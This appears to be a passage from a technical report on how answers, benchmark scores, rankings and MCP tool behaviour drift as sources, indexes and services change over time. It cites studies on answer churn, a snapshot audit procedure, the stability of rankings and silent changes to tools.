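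The index also grew without any of its original pages being edited or removed, whereas edits and removals are a large part of how a council's website changes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much churn to expect from a month of ordinary updates, or from a commercial search engine over the same period. Even within the experiment, churn was about five times as high on Natural Questions as on TriviaQA, so there is no general rate to apply to other systems.

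The system was also not a well-tuned product. On Natural Questions, V4-Flash matched the reference 17.6% of the time without retrieval and 15.1% with all seven shards. An assistant with a small, carefully maintained corpus might give steadier answers, but its answers might change more often if the model knew nothing about the subject and had to rely on the documents.

Using a language model as judge adds some uncertainty, and no human checked the judgments. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judging models at temperature zero, and they still reversed their own verdicts 2.8% and 7.9% of the time. Random errors would make excess churn look smaller. If a judge gave the wrong verdict on 5% of pairs at random, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 9. A consistent bias could distort the result in either direction. When OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol judged the answers to 50 questions again, it agreed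 with the first judge on 95.7% of pairs and put the excess churn at 11.0 points instead of 9.5.

### Answers that ought to change

Changed answers may be improvements. When the council corrects the library's closing time from 4 pm to 1 pm, the assistant's answer should change, yet that change counts towards excess churn just as an error would. Ning and Li accept that churn alone doesn't show harm or justify blocking a release.

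A tester can deal with this by deciding in advance how each source change should affect the system's answers. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, tested systems with 11 kinds of source change, such as adding irrelevant sentences, dividing documents differently and inserting a false statement that contradicted the original. A language model judged whether the evidence for each answer was still intact. If it was, the answer should stay the same; otherwise, the system should change its answer, acknowledge the conflict or decline to answer.

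The tests used only questions that the system consistently answered correctly with the documents and incorrectly without them. Across five datasets, the systems broke the rule in 4.9% to 10.2% of tests on average. Inserting a contradictory statement caused the most failures, with rates from 11.5% to 27.6%. Simply comparing old and new answers would miss some of these failures, because the answer stayed the same when it should have changed.

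Operators can apply the same idea to real updates by keeping separate sets of questions. *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* (2025) describes a test that starts with questions about 2020 to 2023 and documents from those years. The researchers then add documents from 2024, repeat the old questions to check consistency, and ask new ones that depend on the added material. For the council, questions about unchanged facts would test compatibility, and questions about new opening hours would test whether the update had worked.

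If a new retriever loses good answers, the operator can combine its results with those of the old one. Irankhah and Arif alternated results from BM25 and its replacement, keeping the total at ten passages. On HotpotQA, this cut the number of questions that BGE lost from 143 to 40 and increased its net gain from 604 to 669. On Natural Questions, it cut the losses from 97 to 48 but reduced the net gain from 1,177 to 1,024. When combining reduces the net gain, as it did on Natural Questions, the operator has to decide how many improvements to give up to protect existing answers.

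### The four stages of the audit

Ning and Li call their procedure the Snapshot Compatibility Audit. It has four stages:

1. Freeze the comparison. The tester names the two snapshots, chooses questions without looking at the results, and fixes the prompt, the model settings and the number of documents retrieved.
2. Repeat each question. The tester collects at least two answers from each snapshot and varies the order, so that a change in the model service during the test doesn't affect only one of them. Every valid answer counts, including "unknown", because replacing awkward answers would distort the noise floor.
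3. Compare the answers blindly. The judge doesn't know which snapshot produced an answer or whether it is correct. The tester reports agreement within and across the snapshots, the excess churn and its margin of error.
4. Review the changes and decide. The tester looks at stable flips, at gains and losses in accuracy, and at how far the retrieved documents overlap. A person reviews changes that could have serious consequences.

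The acceptable amount of churn depends on the use. The council might accept a different answer about a park's history but not about the deadline for claiming a benefit. Ning and Li recommend the review stage but haven't tested it as a way of deciding on releases, so there is no evidence yet on how many harmful changes it would catch.

The audit also requires the operator to keep the old snapshot, or at least the text retrieved from it and the resulting answers. So even an operator who wants the public service to use current pages has to pin some sources for testing.

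### An index that updates every hour

Many indexes change too often for a full audit after every change. In a question session that Sarah_Gilbert (2024) posted on Microsoft's community site, a Microsoft employee said that the index behind Copilot took in document edits immediately and new shared documents daily.

An audit with 400 questions and two answers to each needs 800 answers from the new snapshot. An hourly audit would need 19,200 a day, even if the tester reused the previous hour's answers for the old snapshot. If the council's assistant handles 1,000 questions a day from residents, testing would require about 19 times as many answers as the public does. Reusing old answers could also lead the tester to mistake a change in the model service for an effect of the index.

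One reply is to test a sample, as Kim and colleagues did with 300 questions from each dataset because testing all of them would have cost too much. But small samples give imprecise results. With 100 questions, the interval for DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran from 4.0 to 14.25 points. With 25 questions, it would be about twice as wide, too wide to distinguish churn of 8.75 points from none.

Random samples also miss rare errors. If an update spoils one answer in 200, a random sample of 100 questions has about a 61% chance of missing every spoiled answer. The council should therefore include its most consequential questions in every test and use the random sample to look for widespread changes.

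Another reply is to run the audit only after a large enough change. *RAGOps* (2025), a guide to operating grounded systems, suggests testing when the software or the distribution of the data changes. But the number of new documents is an unreliable trigger. In Ning and Li's experiment, growing the index from one shard to three caused 7.9 points of excess churn, while growing it from three to seven added twice as many shards and caused 6.3 points. Editing a single page is also enough to change the system's answer about the library's closing time.

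It is also hard to predict which answers will change. The questions with stable flips had an average of 0.8 of their eight documents in common between snapshots, compared with 1.2 for the others, but the relationship was too weak and irregular to rely on. Model updates present the same difficulty. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared warning signs such as the model's confidence and the difference between the old and new models' probabilities, and found that none was best across all the updates. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while the difference in probabilities was more often helpful on harder mathematics and programming.

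An operator can still avoid some unnecessary tests without making a prediction. If a question retrieves exactly the same text in the same order as before, the model receives the same prompt, and the source change can't have affected its answer. The operator can run the retriever alone on every test question each hour, which takes much less compute than generating answers, and ask the model only the questions whose retrieved text has changed. After the sevenfold growth, this check would have ruled out no questions, because none kept the same eight documents. After an hour in which the council edited three pages, it might rule out most of them. For an agent that searches several times, the operator would have to check every search.

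Changes to a model can be much cheaper to detect. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the next token. They calculated that, at GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for repeating a test of 100 algebra questions. Many services don't reveal these probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for prompts on which two next tokens are almost equally likely. On these prompts, a small change to the model can change the visible output.

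These methods work because retraining a model usually alters all its weights, so even an unrelated prompt can reveal the change. An edited web page affects only the answers for which it is retrieved, so a single prompt isn't enough to check a whole index. Operators with their own corpus can find every edit by comparing hashes, but those who rely on live web search have to repeat searches on each subject that matters to them.

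Frequent tests also need a fixed point of comparison. If an operator compares each hourly snapshot only with the previous one, small changes can add up without any one of them causing concern. Comparing only distant snapshots misses temporary changes. In Ning and Li's experiment, the answers to six questions changed when the index grew to three shards and changed back when it grew to seven. An operator could compare each hourly snapshot with the previous one and, perhaps once a week, with an older reference.

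Testing before release also delays corrections. If the council held every edit until an overnight audit, the assistant would keep sending residents to a closed library for the rest of the day. Unless the law requires a new assessment, a full audit makes most sense for an index rebuild, a new encoder or a new way of dividing documents, since these are infrequent and can affect every question. The council could publish ordinary page edits at once and test the related questions right afterwards. With live web search, the operator can't hold changes back, and can respond to a bad result only by restricting the sites the assistant uses or turning search off.

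## How far answers, scores and rankings move over time

Keeping snapshots, saving what a system reads and retesting after each change all cost money. How much of this is worth doing depends partly on how much changes in the sources affect the results. If two months of changes on the web barely affected a test's results, a tester could compare scores from March and May with little error.

Answers, scores and rankings don't always change together. In Ning and Li's experiment, many answers changed while the score stayed almost the same. The scores of all systems can also fall by a similar amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

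### Asking AI search engines the same question again

In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) compared Google's ordinary search results with five systems that search the web and write an answer. In July and August 2025, they ran several thousand queries on everyday subjects, politics, science and shopping, then repeated them about two months later.

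Jaccard similarity measures overlap as the number of links that appeared both times divided by the number of different links that appeared at either time. It averaged 45% for ordinary search and 18% for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its results. For two lists of ten links, these figures correspond to about six and three shared links.

The range of topics in the answers changed much less. For each query, a language model listed the topics that came up in any system's output and checked which of them each output mentioned. The average share of topics covered was nearly the same in both rounds, so a system can cover about as many topics with mostly different sources. But the average wouldn't change if one topic replaced another, and two answers can cover the same topic and disagree about it.

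A second test measured disagreement directly. The team chose 209 yes-or-no questions from real chatbot conversations, asked each one three times (at the start, after five minutes and after 24 hours), and had a language model classify each answer as yes, no or mixed. The table shows how often the later classifications differed from the first. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, but AI Overviews and GPT-4o Search have no temperature setting.

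| System | Changed after 5 minutes | Changed after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, search optional | 9% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-4o Search | 16% | 17% |
| Google AI Overviews | 17% | 16% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 27% | 28% |

In one case, AI Overviews answered that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, and five minutes later that it does. Across all five systems, the rates after a day were within one point of the rates after five minutes, so an extra day of changes on the web made no visible difference.

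The individual rates are approximate. In another round of the same test, with the same settings, AI Overviews changed 11% of its verdicts within five minutes instead of 17%. The rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary questions, because the test included only questions for which another language model gave "yes" a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

Some of the variation doesn't depend on search. The version of GPT-4o that decides whether to search rarely searched on similar questions, yet it still changed 9% of its verdicts, and 18% at its normal temperature. A steadier system also doesn't necessarily give better answers. When the team asked the same version about the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, a trending search that week, it replied that he was alive.

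### How much of this comes from changes in content

A tester can find out how much a day's changes matter by comparing answers from consecutive days with answers from repeated requests on the same day. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) report both in *Don't Measure Once*. They sent 32 German-language prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode over about eight weeks. Then they sent each prompt up to ten times in quick succession and compared runs no more than 24 hours apart. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity of the cited sources and of the brands named in the answers.

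| Subject | Sources, day to day | Sources, repeats | Brands, day to day | Brands, repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Property sales | 0.38 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Sporting goods | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Telecommunications | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

The sources overlapped about as little between repeats as between days. Subtracting the noise floor, as Ning and Li do for answers, leaves almost no change to attribute to the passage of a day. The brands overlapped less between repeats than between days, which the passage of time can't explain. The two sets of data come from different weeks and have different gaps, so differences of a few points between the columns mean little.

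Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, checked whether the cited pages had changed. Sielinski sent 200 queries on each of three consumer topics to Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI's SearchGPT every day for nine days in February 2026. Software extracted the text of each cited page it could open and compared its hash with the previous day's. Most pages from the most-cited websites had not changed, but the websites' shares of the citations kept changing. On SearchGPT, yahoo.com received between 9% and 16% of the citations in answers about vitamins.

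Unchanged pages don't rule out a change in the index or ranking, or a new page that displaced an older one. A second test, with queries every ten minutes for about four hours, leaves much less time for such changes. Even so, Tom's Guide's share of SearchGPT's citations on running gear ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%, and Runner's World's share on Perplexity ranged from 12.0% to 14.6%. (The paper reports results for Gemini too, but also lists Gemini as excluded from this test.)

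Over longer periods, changes that are not due to chance do seem to accumulate. Sielinski ranked websites by their share of citations and measured how closely the rankings from different days agreed, where 1 means the same order. For Gemini's answers on bird feeders, the correlation averaged 0.87 between consecutive days but was 0.69 between the first day and the last. For vitamins, the figures were 0.81 and 0.73. If chance were the only cause, rankings from distant days would agree as closely as those from consecutive days. Running gear showed almost no difference (0.91 and 0.90). A gradual change in Gemini itself could also produce the same pattern as a change on the web.

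Changes in content therefore explain little or none of the movement within a day. Over weeks they probably explain some of it, but none of these studies measures how much. Kirsten and colleagues didn't repeat their link comparison on a single day, so there is no same-day baseline for the 18% for AI Overviews. Google's AI Mode, a related product, shared only 32% of its sources between repeats in the tests by Schulte and colleagues. Much of the turnover in AI Overviews may therefore have appeared even if the searches had been repeated immediately. The 45% for ordinary search probably reflects more real change, because no language model chooses which links to cite.

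The excess answer churn from Ning and Li's enlarged index shows that content can still have a large effect on answers. But someone who asks a live system the same question once in March and once in May can't tell that effect from the variation they would have seen by asking twice, five minutes apart.

### Old answers lose points on the live web

Scores on a live test can fall because the systems do worse or because their answers go out of date before anyone marks them. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *EVERYDAY BENCH*. Each of its 77 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or choosing a product, has fixed criteria but no fixed answer. To mark a submission, software opens the web pages the agent cited and checks whether they support its claims. A language model then scores each part of the work.

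The team took one set of finished submissions for all 77 tasks and marked it three times. The average score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days. The submissions did not change, so the fall came from the marking. Random variation in the marking model is too small to explain it. When the team marked another set five times against the same evidence, the scores ranged only from 85.52% to 86.26%.

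One task asks for a bag under $75 that suits a full day of backpacking. Suppose an agent recommends a $70 bag and the shop raises the price to $80 a week later. The recommendation was right when the agent made it, but the cited page no longer supports it. Some of the lost points may be for facts that were still true, because a shop can also remove a page or block the marking software. The software records a page it can't open as unverified, not false, but the marking model receives that record, which may affect the score.

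The team also did fresh runs of three agents 30 days apart and scored each run promptly. These scores showed no systematic decline. An agent that searches again can find the new price and choose another bag, so the tasks had not become harder overall. The 7.6-point fall over 30 days measures how quickly answers go out of date, and is little evidence of whether the agents would do worse a month later.

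A tester who compares agents on the live web should therefore mark them all after the same delay. Otherwise an agent whose work waited 20 days could lose 6 points relative to one whose work was marked at once. Saving the cited pages before marking, as *Mind2Web 2* does, also removes this problem. A user about to buy the bag, however, needs to know whether the recommendation is still good, which only the live page can show.

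The three agents kept the same order by average score in the fresh runs. This is weak evidence that the ranking is stable, because three agents would repeat the same order by chance one time in six. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 comparisons between agents (87%) came out the same way in both rounds, so an overall ranking can stay the same while about one in eight of these comparisons changes.

### Rankings after a year of changes to software documentation

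Larger studies of rankings usually report Kendall's tau, which compares two orderings pair by pair:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If four systems finish in the order A, B, C, D one year and A, C, B, D the next, five of the six pairs keep their order and one pair, B and C, swaps. Kendall's tau is then (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A tau of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means half the pairs have swapped, and −1 means the order is reversed.

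In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) used this measure on FreshStack, a benchmark for retrievers of technical documents. They took 203 questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building software on language models, from the programmers' site Stack Overflow. They built two versions of a corpus from the same ten software repositories, one as of October 2024 and one as of October 2025. Between those dates, LangChain's own repository shrank by 67%, from 11,037 chunks of text to 3,628.

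The questions remained answerable, as the 2025 corpus supported all but one of the 640 key facts into which the team had divided the reference answers. Much of the material now appeared in related projects. LangChain's own repository supplied 51% of the relevant documents in 2024 but only 25% a year later, while the share from a competitor, LlamaIndex, rose from 16% to 23%. For a question about an error loading PDF files, the number of relevant documents rose from 12 to 26, and they were now spread over six repositories.

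The team tested 14 retrieval models on both versions, which gives 91 pairs of models. The last column of the table shows the number of swapped pairs for each tau.

| Measure | What earns a high score | Kendall's tau | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@50 | Finding most of the relevant documents in the top 50 | 0.978 | 1 |
| α-nDCG@10 | Putting documents that support different facts near the top of the first 10 | 0.846 | 7 |
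| Coverage@20 | Supporting as many of the key facts as possible in the top 20 | 0.692 | 14 |

On recall, the only two models that swapped places had been 0.012 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. On coverage, the BGE model rose from ninth place to joint fourth, and the smallest Qwen3 model fell from fifth to ninth. The two larger Qwen3 models took the first two places on all three measures in both years. Someone who chose a retriever from the 2024 results would still have had one of the best in 2025, but the order in the middle of the table was less dependable.

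This stability is partly due to the subject matter. When developers move code, a copy or a similar version often survives in another project. Kuissi and colleagues point out that a source such as Wikipedia may behave differently, because the correct answer itself can change. They also identified the relevant documents again for the 2025 corpus. A tester who kept the 2024 list would have penalised retrievers for failing to find files that no longer existed.

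The method may also favour stability. In both years, the team collected candidate documents using four of the 14 retrieval models it ranked. Relevant documents that none of the four found don't count, which could help the same models each time.

### Rankings that hold while leads shrink

LongEval is an annual research exercise in which teams build search systems and the organisers test them on later data. For its 2025 web task, the French search engine Qwant supplied monthly snapshots of documents, queries and clicks (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025, *LongEval at CLEF 2025*). Teams could train on data up to February 2023, and the organisers then tested the same systems on data from March to August.

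Kendall's tau between the system rankings was 0.930 for March and May and 0.893 for March and August, so only about 5% of pairs of systems had swapped order over the longer period. The scores fell much more than the rankings changed. The table shows nDCG@10 scores for the three best systems in August and for BM25, an older word-matching method. nDCG@10 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results appear near the top of the first ten.

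| System | March | May | August | Lead over BM25, March | Lead over BM25, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 | 0.205 | 0.127 |
| Past-relevance baseline | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.374 | 0.247 | 0.120 |
| RACOON, run 1 | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.368 | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| BM25 | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 | – | – |

The three leading systems lost between 22% and 33% of their March scores, while BM25 lost 10%. The order of those three also reversed, and RACOON's system went from first to last. The winner can change even when tau across a long list of entries is 0.893, and the winner may be the only part of the ranking that a buyer cares about.

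The history-based systems may have declined because their data aged. The baseline promotes documents that earlier users found relevant, and RACOON's search system also used relevance data from previous months. Both lost at least half of their lead over BM25. RISE's system, which relied more on rewriting queries and on page titles, lost 38%. But queries and clicks changed along with the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much of any decline was due to changes in the corpus.

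Rankings changed substantially in LongEval's other task, a search of scientific papers. Tau between the late 2024 and January 2025 rankings was only 0.500, so about a quarter of the pairs of systems had swapped order within roughly two months. The best system in January scored 0.292, but it had scored only 0.102 in the first period, well behind the leaders' 0.161. The first test used only 99 queries and the second used 492 different ones, so chance and the change of queries probably explain part of the difference.

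### The same website with a new design

A website can also change its layout while keeping its content. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate web design from different periods. Early versions may have a search box at the bottom of the page or no table of contents, and a modern version of the shop shows pop-up advertisements. The articles, products and tasks are the same in every version, so only the design can explain a consistent difference in an agent's results.

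The table shows the percentage of tasks two small open models completed using screenshots with the clickable parts marked. Versions 1 to 5 run from oldest to newest, and version 6 is mostly a minimal design.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |

Gemma wins on the first three versions and Qwen on the last three, so a test on any one version would have given a misleading ranking. When Qwen read the pages' code instead of screenshots, its results ranged only from 20.4% to 27.8% across versions. People completed more than 95% of the tasks.

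Training on a single design made the problem worse. Ishmam and Marino trained a text-reading model, Qwen-3 4B, on the oldest version. It then completed 23.0% of the tasks on that version but only 9.7% on version 5, compared with 18.8% for the untrained model. After training on versions 1 to 5, it completed 29.7% on the unseen version 6. These models are far weaker than current commercial agents, and the designs span decades, so the figures don't indicate how an ordinary redesign would affect a good agent. But they show that a change to a source can affect two systems very differently even if the content stays the same.

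### Why rankings can outlast scores

A simple model explains both the stable rankings and the exceptions. Let the score of system *i* at time *t* be

*s*ᵢ(*t*) = *a*ᵢ + *d*(*t*) + *u*ᵢ(*t*)

Here *a*ᵢ is the system's general ability, *d*(*t*) is the effect of conditions that help or hurt every system equally, and *u*ᵢ(*t*) is everything particular to that system at that time, including chance. When a tester compares two systems at the same time, the shared term cancels:

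*s*ᵢ(*t*) − *s*ⱼ(*t*) = (*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ) + (*u*ᵢ(*t*) − *u*ⱼ(*t*))

If harder questions one month lower every system's score equally, the ranking stays the same. The ranking changes only when the systems' scores shift by different amounts and the difference exceeds the gap between them. In TimeWarp, Gemma led Qwen by 4.8 points on version 1. On version 4, Gemma scored 7.4 points higher than it had on version 1, and Qwen scored 18.8 points higher. That 11.4-point difference put Qwen 6.6 points ahead.

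Real changes don't fit the model exactly. The leads in LongEval shrank as the scores fell, so conditions didn't change every system's score by the same number of points. But the model explains why systems with very different scores usually keep their order, while those with similar scores often swap places.

The shared term cancels only if the tester runs both systems on the same sources at the same time, as the FreshStack and LongEval teams did. Their results therefore don't support comparing one agent's score from March with another's from May. In LongEval, a system from the team 3DS2A scored 0.402 in March, and one from the team RISE scored 0.381 in August. A reader with only those two figures would choose 3DS2A's system, although RISE's scored higher in both months, by 0.487 to 0.402 in March and 0.381 to 0.337 in August.

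A tester who has to compare results from different dates can run a fixed reference system on each date. Suppose one agent scored 50% in March, a rival scored 56% in May, and the reference system rose from 40% to 45% in between. About 5 of the rival's 6 extra points would probably come from easier conditions, such as better pages or, on a public benchmark, leaked answers. Cancellieri and colleagues use BM25 as such a reference. The correction works only if changes affect the reference about as much as the other systems. Between March and August, BM25's score fell by 0.028 while the score of RACOON's system fell by 0.178, so correcting with BM25 would have accounted for only a small part of the larger fall.

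### Which results a decision depends on

A council choosing between two assistants mainly needs a ranking, which it can get by testing both on the same day. The evidence suggests that a clear winner will often still be ahead some months later. If the better assistant costs more, the council also needs to know the size of its lead, which is less stable. In LongEval, the leading systems lost 38% to 57% of their advantage over BM25 in five months.

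If a council requires an assistant to answer 95% of questions about benefit deadlines correctly, an assistant whose accuracy has fallen to 80% doesn't meet that standard, even if it is still better than its rivals. The council has to repeat the test on current sources often enough to notice a fall in accuracy before many residents receive wrong answers.

A developer who wants to know whether six months of work has improved an agent can compare the scores of the old and new versions by testing both on one frozen snapshot or, if the old model is still available, by running them side by side on the live web.

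Only a question-by-question comparison, such as Ning and Li's audit, can show that the answer about one deadline has changed from right to wrong. Rankings and averages are therefore not enough for a resident who acts on a single answer.

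## Tools that change under an unchanged version number

A council can pin its own documents by saving a copy of them, but it can't do this with a calendar service that another organisation runs. It can record the service's version number, but this helps only if the number changes whenever the service's behaviour does.

### How an agent learns what a tool does

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A developer offers tools by running a program called an MCP server, and the AI application connects to it through a built-in client. Developers download the protocol's main software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the project's announcement of its July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

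Under the Model Context Protocol specification (*Tools*, 2026), a client first requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns a definition for each tool, with a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which states what information the tool needs and in what form. In the specification's example, the get_weather tool has the description "Get current weather information for a location" and requires one input, a city name or zip code.

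The application gives these definitions to the model. If a user asks about the weather in New York, the model chooses get_weather and supplies the city. The client sends this call to the server, which returns a short report with a temperature of 72°F. The model doesn't receive the tool's code, so it relies on the description of what the tool does.

MCP standardises the form of the tool list, the call and the response, but not how a tool produces its response. A tool's definition has no field for a version number. A server may change its tool list, and should then notify clients that have asked for such notices. The notice doesn't specify what changed, so the client has to fetch the list again. MCP has no equivalent notice for a tool that keeps its definition but starts giving different answers. Clients may also reuse an old list for a while. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires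 servers to send hints about this reuse, and the specification's example sets a limit of five minutes.

Model Context Protocol's rules for the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers that is still in preview, require every published record to have its own version, and nobody can edit a record after it is published. But the record only describes the server and gives its location, which is either a package to install or the web address of a remote service. For a remote service, the rules recommend that the record's version match the service's own, but they don't require the service to stay the same. The rules include no equivalent of Anthropic's commitment not to change the weights behind a model ID.

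A tool can change in four ways. Suppose the council's assistant uses a tool that returns the opening hours of public buildings.

| What changes | Example | Does the definition change? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A new sentence advises looking up the building's code first | Yes |
| Interface | The tool stops accepting names and requires a code | Yes |
| Response | The same call returns different hours, or hours in another time zone | No |
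| Availability | The call returns an error, or nothing | No |

### A benchmark built on live services

Researchers ran into unavailable tools before MCP existed. *ToolLLM* (2023) introduced ToolBench, a collection of tasks that used 16,464 live interfaces from a commercial marketplace. In *StableToolBench* (2024), Guo, Cheng and colleagues tested those interfaces some months later and found that only 44.4% of calls succeeded. They also repeated part of the original benchmark with the same date-stamped version of ChatGPT, and all four methods they tried scored lower than before.

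Besides the failed calls, erratic marking was probably also a cause. ToolBench used a language model to mark the answers, and three runs of one method on the same tasks gave pass rates of 50.5%, 46.5% and 55.0%. To measure the effect of failures separately, Guo and colleagues improved the marking and then disabled 10%, 20% and 50% of the working tools. Scores fell considerably.

Their replacement, StableToolBench, looks for a saved response first, then tries the real service, and has a language model invent one only if both fail. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) trained a model to imitate more than 7,000 services.

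MCP gives tool calls a common format, but it doesn't keep a server running. When MCP spread, some researchers hoped it would make live tools dependable enough for testing. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) describes it as a stable, unified interface and a way to overcome the instability of earlier services.

### Servers that fail and tools that developers rewrite

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, tested 1,869 remote MCP servers listed on Smithery, a hosting platform, every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth, a drop of more than a quarter. The team attributes the drop to software conflicts introduced by updates, but the error codes it recorded can't distinguish permanent closures from temporary failures.

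The team also studied servers that users install on their own computers, using the published histories of 515 packages. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first versions and withdrawn another 22.1%. These figures cover each package's whole history, so they aren't monthly rates.

An operator can avoid such changes by continuing to run an old version, if it still works. Liu and colleagues downloaded 1,461 packages with their histories and kept the 515 they could deploy. They report that old versions often fail because a web address no longer works or because other software the package needs has changed.

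Because real old versions were unreliable, the team simulated updates to test their effect on agents. They took 123 working servers with 1,272 tools and had Claude Opus 4.5 edit the code as a developer might, making one kind of change per round. They instructed the model to preserve the original functions, and they tested the edited tools. Agents then attempted 201 tasks with the original servers, with servers edited three times and with servers edited five times. A language model scored how well the agents fulfilled each task, from 1 to 10.

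| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 performed slightly worse than the other two leading models on the original servers, but clearly better after five rounds. A test on the original servers alone would not have shown this difference. Weaker models such as Gemma lost little or no performance.

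Adding a tool did the most harm, lowering the score by 0.96 points on average. Adding one while revising related descriptions lowered it by 0.90, and rewriting a tool's description lowered it by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13, and replacing a tool or removing unneeded inputs made almost no difference. These estimates are rough because several kinds of change often affected the same task, and the team divided the effect equally among them.

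A rewritten description can mislead an agent even if the tool works as before. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai using a ticket tool that accepted city names or station codes. With the original description, the agent used the city names and received all the trains. The new description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent then looked them up, searched between only two stations and missed the other trains. Its score fell from full marks to 5.

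The drops in score may partly reflect the tasks, because the team wrote them for the original servers and kept only those that an agent could complete on those servers. A smaller test on 50 real older versions supports this explanation. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on 86 tasks with the current versions and 6.63 with the older ones. Scores were lower with later versions in the simulation and with earlier versions in the real histories, so the agents may have done worse with any version other than the one the tasks were written for. Older versions may also lack features that some tasks need. The effect still matters to operators, because their prompts and tests were also written for the tools available at the time.

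### What the registry can show

Two studies used the official registry to measure change across many more servers. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) used hashes to detect edits across 120 copies of the registry from 30 April to 28 July. Within 30 days, the record had changed for 11.9% of servers and the description for 3.3%.

The daily rate gives a misleading impression of how widespread the changes are. On a typical day, about 1.465% of records changed. If a different set of servers changed at random each day, the share changed after 30 days would be

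1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%

which is three times the measured figure. The difference arises because the same servers change again and again. Three quarters of the servers never changed during the study, and the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes.

Bharti found that rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most often would catch only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed later. Few servers' descriptions had changed before, and new servers, which change most, had no history. Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever the hash of its description changes, and also checking the whole catalogue regularly.

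In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, their packages or the address of their remote service. This is about 21% of all servers, which is consistent with Bharti's finding that most don't change. Kraishan calls a change "silent" when the description or destination changes but the names and identifiers stay the same, and 40.6% of the 8,900 servers had at least one. The most common silent change was a rewritten description. Kraishan also found that 370 servers had moved their remote service to a different host, and considers most of these moves routine migrations.

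These silent changes did come with new version numbers, because the registry doesn't allow edits to a published record. They are silent because users who have already installed the server aren't notified through the protocol. To find changes under the same version number, a researcher would need to know what the tools were like in each version, but the registry's format has no place for tool definitions, and Kraishan found none in the 72,606 records. The descriptions that Bharti tracked are summaries of a whole server, at most 100 characters long, and are separate from the descriptions that a model reads when it chooses a tool.

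### Seven tools that changed under fixed versions

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether tool responses change while the version stays the same. They ran 16 published MCP servers at exact, recorded versions and sent a fixed set of test calls to 59 read-only tools. They made each call three times at the start to measure how much responses varied between identical calls, then repeated the calls eleven times over 77 days.

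Software removed details that change at every call, such as timestamps, and scored the difference between the old and new responses from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). If a tool's first responses were identical, any later difference counted as a change. For the other tools, the difference had to exceed the variation among their first responses, much as Ning and Li subtract the noise floor from changes in answers.

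Seven tools changed, although the recorded version of every server stayed the same.

| Tool | Difference from the first responses | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Current weather | 1.00 throughout | New weather data |
| Weather forecast | 0.48 to 0.71 | New weather data |
| Air quality | 0.23 to 0.29 | New weather data |
| AWS documentation recommender | 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days, 1.00 from day 55 | Unexplained change in the online service it queries |
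| Two file tools | 1.00 after reinstallation | A different version of a supporting library |
| One tool from a demonstration server | 0.80 after reinstallation | A different version of a supporting library |

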